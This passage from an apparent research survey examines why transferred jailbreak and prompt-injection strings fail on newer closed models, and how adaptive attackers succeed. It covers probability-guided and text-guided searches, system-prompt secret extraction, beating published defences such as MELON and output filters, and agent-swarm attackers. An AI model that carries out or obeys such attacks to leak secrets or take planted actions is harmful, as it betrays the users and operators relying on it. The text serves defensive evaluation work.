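### Filters on inputs and outputs

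A provider can also stop a string before the model reads it. Perplexity filters are the clearest example, and the evidence for them does come from optimized strings. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. A jumble of word parts and brackets might get a probability of 1 in 10,000 per token, for a perplexity of 10,000.

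Averaging perplexity over a whole message can hide a short attack string. Suppose an email has 200 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, followed by a 20-token attack string with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole email is only about 35. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time would find a stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter on GCG strings optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that every plain request would pass. At most 1% of the requests with GCG strings added got through the simple filter, and none got through the ten-token version.

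They then added perplexity to GCG's loss so that the search would also favour natural text. At one setting, nearly all the strings passed the simple filter and about 20% passed the ten-token version, but the strings worked hardly better than no attack. GCG couldn't find text that was both natural and effective, but later methods could. A perplexity filter doesn't block fluent text, regardless of its content, and some of the fluent strings from Lian and colleagues' SRA+ worked even on GPT-5.

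The filters also block some ordinary users' prompts. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the simple version blocked about 6% of harmless prompts and the ten-token version about 9%. They call this untenable if the system drops the prompts outright. A looser threshold would block fewer harmless prompts but let more attacks through.

There is little sign that providers of closed models rely on perplexity filtering, though it could explain why nonsense strings fail on these models while readable attacks sometimes work. The safeguards providers describe are trained to recognize harmful content or injected instructions. In many Anthropic products, probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier in the company's coding product can also block dangerous actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card, mentions production classifiers that make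 jailbreaks much harder.

These safeguards can't explain much of the improvement reported in the system cards. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without them, and Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the probes for prompt injection. Filters may matter more in outside studies such as Lian and colleagues' test of GPT-5, where it is often unclear whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

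### Reasoning, distance and the interface

Many recent closed models reason before they answer, which could give them a chance to notice that an instruction came from the wrong place. Hofer and colleagues ran the closest test of this with transferred strings. Their strings from Qwen3-4B worked less often on the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B than on the ordinary one, by about three percentage points for single-task strings and seven for universal ones. They conclude that reasoning adds modest robustness, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Even if reasoning caused the whole difference, that difference is far too small to explain success rates below 2% on GPT-5.

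Models can also resist fixed attacks without much reasoning. In OpenAI's test of the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model resisted all the known injections in connected services at its lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning may even create new openings for attackers. An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which presumably imitate the model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

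Closed models may also be harder to reach because they now differ more from the source models. Researchers still use small source models, some of them from 2023, while closed models have grown and had years of further training. Size alone doesn't seem to matter much, judging by the larger Qwen models, but further training might matter more. Du and colleagues found that attack strings transferred far less between an original model and a version with their defensive fine-tuning, even though most of the weights were identical. But they designed that fine-tuning to change which strings a search finds, so a provider's ordinary updates might not have the same effect.

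*AnchorRep* (2026) trains an open-weight model to represent text less like other models do, in an attempt to make GCG strings from those models fail. The defence worked as well on strings optimized for a different category of harm as on strings for the same category, which suggests that it disrupts something the strings have in common across topics. This result is the most direct evidence that distance between models' representations can reduce transfer, although such training might also make the model better at refusing. It doesn't show that distance protects closed models, whose developers have had other reasons to train them.

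Providers can also restrict their interfaces. Some interfaces return token probabilities, and some let the customer write the first words of the model's reply, so an attacker could supply the agreeable opening that GCG strings are optimized to produce. Removing either feature makes a closed model harder to attack, but it doesn't explain why directly transferred strings fail, because direct transfer uses neither. These restrictions matter for attackers who want to improve a string by querying the target.

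### Whether attackers have tried hard enough

The low rates might be due more to the limits of the attacks than to the robustness of the models. Hofer and colleagues used a single source model with 4 billion parameters, and their longest GCG searches took about a day on one graphics processor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computation as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. No published attempt to transfer strings from open-weight models has used close to that much computation.

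More ambitious attacks have also transferred better. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues evolved conversations on gpt-oss-120b, a much larger source model, and the best of them usually worked on GPT-5, where GCG's short strings had failed.

Running the same search for longer probably wouldn't help. *AnchorRep* tested 15 GCG strings on requests other than the ones they were made for. Strings with a loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3% of the other requests. The best string had a loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1%, more than any of the low-loss strings. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, strings made with only ten steps of GCG worked on other requests 30% of the time, though the strings may have contributed little to some of these successes because Mistral-7B is weakly protected. These tests measured transfer to new requests, not new models, but Zou and colleagues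 also saw transfer between models decline late in a search. Using more varied source models, or making many strings and choosing among them, would be a better use of extra effort.

Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, however. GCG did much worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.1 in Lian and colleagues' test, and Gray Swan's attacks did much worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases the attackers put the same effort into the older and newer models. Wen and colleagues also put considerable effort into training attackers on open-weight models, but those attackers never succeeded on GPT-5. Most likely, newer models and their safeguards are harder to attack by transfer, but weak attacks make them look safer than they are.

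### A comparison that would separate the causes

No published study appears to separate these causes. Doing so would require three versions of the same model: the original, one with extra training on instruction conflicts, and a control with the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks. Researchers would test all three with the same strings, optimized on several unrelated source models. They would also run a new search on each version, using its weights.

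The direct search matters because training and distance predict different results:

| Main cause | Strings from other models | Strings from a search on the version itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conflicts | Fail mostly on the conflict-trained version | Also become harder to find on that version |
| Distance from the source | Fail on both retrained versions | Remain easy to find on all three |

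If both causes matter, fewer transferred strings should work on the conflict-trained version than on the control, and the direct search should show how much of the difference is real resistance. To test reasoning, researchers could switch it on and off without changing the weights. To test filters, they could record which strings each filter blocks and send those to the model anyway. To test effort, they could add source models and allow more strings per request, then check whether the success rate on the conflict-trained version keeps rising.

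OpenAI could run much of this on GPT-5-mini, since it has the weights from before and after IH-Challenge training. Outsiders could do it on an open-weight model, because Guo and colleagues released the exercises and the grading programs.

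## How an outside attacker adapts without the target's weights

Many of the low success rates on recent closed models come from tests in which researchers sent the attack strings unchanged. A real attacker, such as the user who wants the shop's staff discount code, can read the refusal, change the string and try again, practising on an open-weight model between tries.

### What an attacker can do with public weights

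The simplest way for an attacker to use public weights is to run the model on their own computer and test any number of strings without a provider seeing the attempts. A standard GCG search scores about 256,000 strings. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, estimated that sending that many queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $18 for one harmful request at early 2024 prices. The provider could also notice so many nearly identical messages.

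Attackers can also test their attacks on a copy of a defence, because developers publish many defences. One example is MELON, which runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. When they gave the search a full description of MELON, it produced attacks that take effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

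The same search also had access to the confidence scores of the detectors it was meant to evade. A live product wouldn't normally show these scores to an outsider, but three of the four detectors in the study are public, so an attacker could get the scores by running a private copy. An attacker couldn't practice this way against a provider that keeps its filters secret.

An attacker can also use a prompt developed on one model as a starting point for attacking another. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, wrote a long jailbreak prompt by hand and tuned it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unchanged prompt failed on all 50 harmful requests they tested on Llama-3-8B. They then added a short string to the prompt and improved it by random search on Llama-3-8B, and the attack succeeded on all 50. On Llama-2-7B, the same steps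 raised the success rate from 0% to 50%. The rate reached 100% when they began each search with a string that had already worked on an easier request.

Those strings transferred to some extent from the 7B model to the 13B one, though a new search on each size worked better. Reusing a prompt from another model doesn't always help. The prompt had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, and a random search starting from it improved that little. The researchers had to rewrite the prompt for GPT-4o, which raised the rate to 72%, and a search then raised it to 100%.

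### Four stages of adaptation

The table follows the shop's attacker as they get more information from the target.

| Stage | What the attacker observes | What the provider can see | What the provider can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one fixed string | Whether it worked, at most | One odd message | Little, except by filtering it |
| Chooses among many transferred strings | Which ones worked | Many versions of one request | Number of tries |
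| Searches using the target's probabilities | How close each failure came | Hundreds or thousands of similar messages | Probabilities and number of tries |
| Searches using the target's text | Refusals, partial leaks, the target's own opinion of an attack | Dozens to thousands of messages, often worded differently | Number of tries, visible reasoning |

The shop's chat window returns only text, but the attacker can buy access to the same closed model from its provider, give it an imitation of the shop's system prompt with an invented code, and search there. The provider may see much more of this search than the shop, which sees nothing until the attacker sends it the finished string. The attacker must first find out or guess which model the shop uses.

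In the second stage, the attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. Andriushchenko and colleagues optimized strings on GPT-4, itself a closed model, and sent them to Anthropic's models, repeating the attempts because the replies vary. Claude 3 Sonnet complied with every request and Claude 3 Haiku with 98%, but Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus complied with none. When every string fails, the attacker can't tell which one came closest and so has no basis for choosing which to improve.

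### Search guided by the target's probabilities

If the provider returns token probabilities, the attacker can use them to rank the strings that failed. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach, and Sitawarin and colleagues published much the same idea in the same month. An open-weight model screens a large batch of candidate strings, and the attacker sends only the most promising ones to the target. The attacker then uses the target's probabilities to choose which string to continue the search from. In Hayase and colleagues' main test, the open-weight model screened 8,192 candidates for every 32 that the target scored.

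The goal was to make the target output an exact harmful sentence, which is harder than getting any harmful answer. Strings optimized on Vicuna-13B and sent unchanged to Vicuna-7B never achieved this. When the search used feedback from Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 38.8%. But that search was allowed about 400 times as many queries as the attacks on closed models, so an attacker who pays per query would do worse on a target like this.

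Hayase and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older closed model, succeeded for 79.6% of sentences at a cost of at most 10 cents each, and for 86.0% at up to 20 cents. Much of this success came from the starting string, which repeated the sentence they wanted the model to produce. That string alone worked for 28% of the sentences, while searches from random text succeeded on only two of the first 20. The screening model was a version of Mistral 7B without safety training, and the researchers considered it unsuitable for direct transfer. An open-weight model can therefore help an attacker even if strings optimized on it would never transfer.

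Sitawarin and colleagues instead tried to overcome refusals, using Vicuna-7B as the screening model and up to 25,000 queries per request. They compared their method, PAL, with TAP, in which a language model writes the attacks. The costs are averages per successful attack.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | Cost | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 80% | $1.34 | 58% | $1.68 |
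| PAL | 78% | $0.24 | 70% | $0.53 |
| PAL, training Vicuna on the target's answers | 84% | $0.40 | 74% | $0.88 |

Training Vicuna on the target's answers is a small-scale version of the distillation that improved transfer between open-weight models. Here it helped the attack succeed on only two or three more requests out of 50, and on Llama-2-7B the attack succeeded on three fewer. The screening seems more valuable, since PAL succeeded on 48% of requests on Llama-2-7B, compared with 26% for a similar search that used no open-weight model.

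OpenAI has since restricted the information these attacks relied on. Around September 2023, it stopped returning probabilities for text that the customer supplies. Hayase and colleagues worked around this by combining other features of the interface, at a higher cost, but OpenAI blocked that method too in March 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider both 2024 attacks ineffective after the change. Their own search needed only the probability that the reply would begin with one agreeable word, which was usually among the 20 probabilities that OpenAI still returned. On GPT-4 Turbo, this search raised their success rate from 28% to 96%.

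The probabilities that OpenAI returned were also slightly random, even for identical queries. This made the search less efficient but didn't stop it.

### Search guided by text alone

Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities for an attacker to use as feedback. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that uses the target's answers instead. It shows the target two versions of an attack, asks which is more likely to work, and continues from the version the target picks. The search relies on comparisons because models are better at them than at rating their own confidence, where they tend to give the same few numbers.

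They tested this on 56 prompt injections adapted from AgentDojo, with these results:

| Target | Before the search | Search using probabilities | Search using text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

On GPT-4o, the searches with and without probabilities differ by a single case, so hiding the probabilities would have given almost no protection in this test. Hiding them would have mattered more in the study's image attacks, which change pixels instead of words. On GPT-4o mini, those attacks succeeded 87.7% of the time with probabilities and 50.8% without.

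Some of the improvement over the first column may come from trying many strings rather than from the model's comparisons. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often random strings would have worked with the same number of tries. They checked the comparisons on an open-weight Qwen model, whose real probabilities they could see. The model sometimes accepted a worse new version, but only when the two were close. More often it rejected a better one, which slows the search but doesn't make the string worse.

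Starting from an existing attack also helps. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, jailbreak searches that began with Andriushchenko and colleagues' prompt always succeeded and took 12.5 queries on average. Searches that began with random text succeeded 78% of the time and took 27.9 queries on average. The benefit of starting with a transferred attack is clearest in the image tests. On Claude Opus 4, images made on open models succeeded 31.6% of the time and a search from scratch succeeded 26.3% of the time, but a search that started from those images succeeded 64.9% of the time.

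A provider can train a model to refuse such comparisons, and GPT-4o mini already refused them when the attacks were jailbreaks. But an attacker can also learn from ordinary replies. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a situation close to the shop's. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned its safety filters off, and had a language model attack it. The attacking model sent ten messages per round and rewrote the ones that had leaked the most.

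With an added instruction never to reveal credentials, the model leaked no secrets in full over the first 25 rounds but leaked them in round 49, after nearly 500 messages. A prompt that ranked the system's instructions above the user's lasted 247 rounds. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so which prompt lasts longer could easily change in a repeat. In both cases the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, so a short test could have missed the weakness.

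Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The researchers claim that every defence relying on the model broke, but when they combined all of these defences, 5,000 messages extracted a few fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets.

They recommend a filter in the application's own code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 messages, but a reply counted as a leak only if it contained the exact text, ignoring capitalization, which is nearly the same check the filter makes. A reply that spelled out a secret with a space after each letter could get past the filter and still count as safe. PLeak's queries got past a similar filter on the Poe applications by having the model put a symbol before each sentence.

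In the study's tests of newer models, GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all three secrets within 300. But the system prompts in these tests didn't include an added instruction to keep the secrets, so the results don't show how well either model would follow one.

### From low transfer to robustness

These searches show why a failed string is weak evidence that a model is robust. A transfer rate is only a lower bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate, so if the transfer rate is 0%, the adaptive attacker's success rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

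Andriushchenko and colleagues found that strings transferred from GPT-4 succeeded on 0% of requests to Claude 3 Opus, while another method succeeded on 100%. Anthropic's interface let customers write the first words of the model's reply, so the researchers supplied an agreeable opening. This also worked on Claude 2.1, although it took up to 100 tries per request and the automated judge counted some harmless replies as successes.

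Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% on most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a success rate as low as 1% against these two defences, and the paper reports that an adaptive search raised it above 95% for both.

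The results vary by model and defence. The 1% comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model already trained to resist injections, and the search raised it to 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack already got past the two defences 28% and 21% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive search reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

The study also ran the search against four models with no added defence, using 80 AgentDojo cases and up to 800 queries for each:

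| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The fixed attack's results did show which two models were harder to attack. But Meta-SecAlign looks seven times as safe as the Llama model it came from under the fixed attack, and hardly safer at all under adaptive search. Its extra training mostly slowed the search, which needed more than twice as many queries. A fixed test may therefore roughly indicate how much work an attack will take, even when it is badly wrong about whether the attack will succeed.

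None of these searches used gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models because a small change in wording can change the reply unpredictably. They recommend working directly with text. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, where the success rate was 96%, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

People often do better than automated search. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that the search had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

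A failed adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, because a better attacker may succeed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then built an attacker from 16 copies of a language model, which share notes and their best attempts. The attacker had to make an agent take harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording invented blood pressure readings while booking a tutoring session.

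With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and 100 cases per target, the success rates were as follows:

| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

When the three Flash models attacked Argon instead, none broke a single case within 150 queries. A tester with only those attackers could have concluded that Argon was immune. Argon is nonetheless far more robust than the earlier models, even against the strongest attacker in the study.

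Kurakin and colleagues also gave the attackers a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. The collection raised a weak attacker's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 9% to 27%, but raised Argon's only from 65% to 66%. Strategies taken from attacks on other models may matter less as attackers improve.

### Queries, bans and cost as barriers

Most outsiders may be unable to attack under these conditions, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's external defences and ran the attacking models without safety classifiers. Open-weight attacking models, which anyone can run, did much worse. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each succeeded in about 3% of cases on Argon within 150 queries.

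One of their smaller tests was closer to an outsider's position. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, with the external defences on, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 queries. With the defences off and 150 queries, the same attacker had succeeded in almost 90% of cases against that model. The cases and goals also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the defences caused.

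Money alone is a weak barrier. The 2024 attacks cost less than a dollar per success, and although newer models may cost more per query, newer attacks need far fewer queries. The number of queries matters more if the provider is watching for attacks. Suppose it recognizes each attacking query with probability q and then closes the account. The chance that an account survives n queries is

(1 − q)ⁿ

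If q is 1% (an invented figure), an account has an 88% chance of avoiding a ban over the 13 queries that a typical success took on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 56% chance over the 58 queries for GPT-5 Mini. Over the full 320 queries against Argon, the chance falls to 4%. A defence that only slows an attacker down can therefore help a lot when the provider also bans accounts.

None of these studies measured how often providers ban attackers. An attacker who loses an account may open another and continue from the best string so far, so bans probably hinder an attack more often than they end it. Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by looking for many similar queries in a row. Sitawarin and colleagues mention the same idea but doubt that it would work for language models. Screening candidates on an open-weight model leaves fewer queries to detect, and attacks that a language model rewords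 each time should be harder to link than strings that differ by one token.

The barriers are strongest when an attacker gets no feedback, as when someone plants text in a stranger's email. Even then, the attacker may be able to test the attack first from their own account on the same product. If they can't, a low transfer rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from that attacker.

### What a test report should include

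A single success rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge an attack. For transferred strings, a report should also name the source models and state how often the strings worked on them and how many were sent per request. For an adaptive attack, it should name the attacking model and give success rates at several query limits. Argon's results range from 0% to 34% depending on the attacking model and the query limit.

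The report should also state what the attacker could observe. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries when its reasoning was hidden, but failed in 8% of cases when the attacker could read that reasoning. The report should also say whether the attacker knew how the defence worked and list the filters that were running.

A robustness figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the defence disrupts ordinary use. With PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, their search attack succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate for any defence on that model. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

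People should read the attacks that an automated scorer counts as successes. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue repetition, so the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people, as well as automated attackers, try to break the system with full knowledge of its defences, and that developers make it easy for outsiders to do the same.
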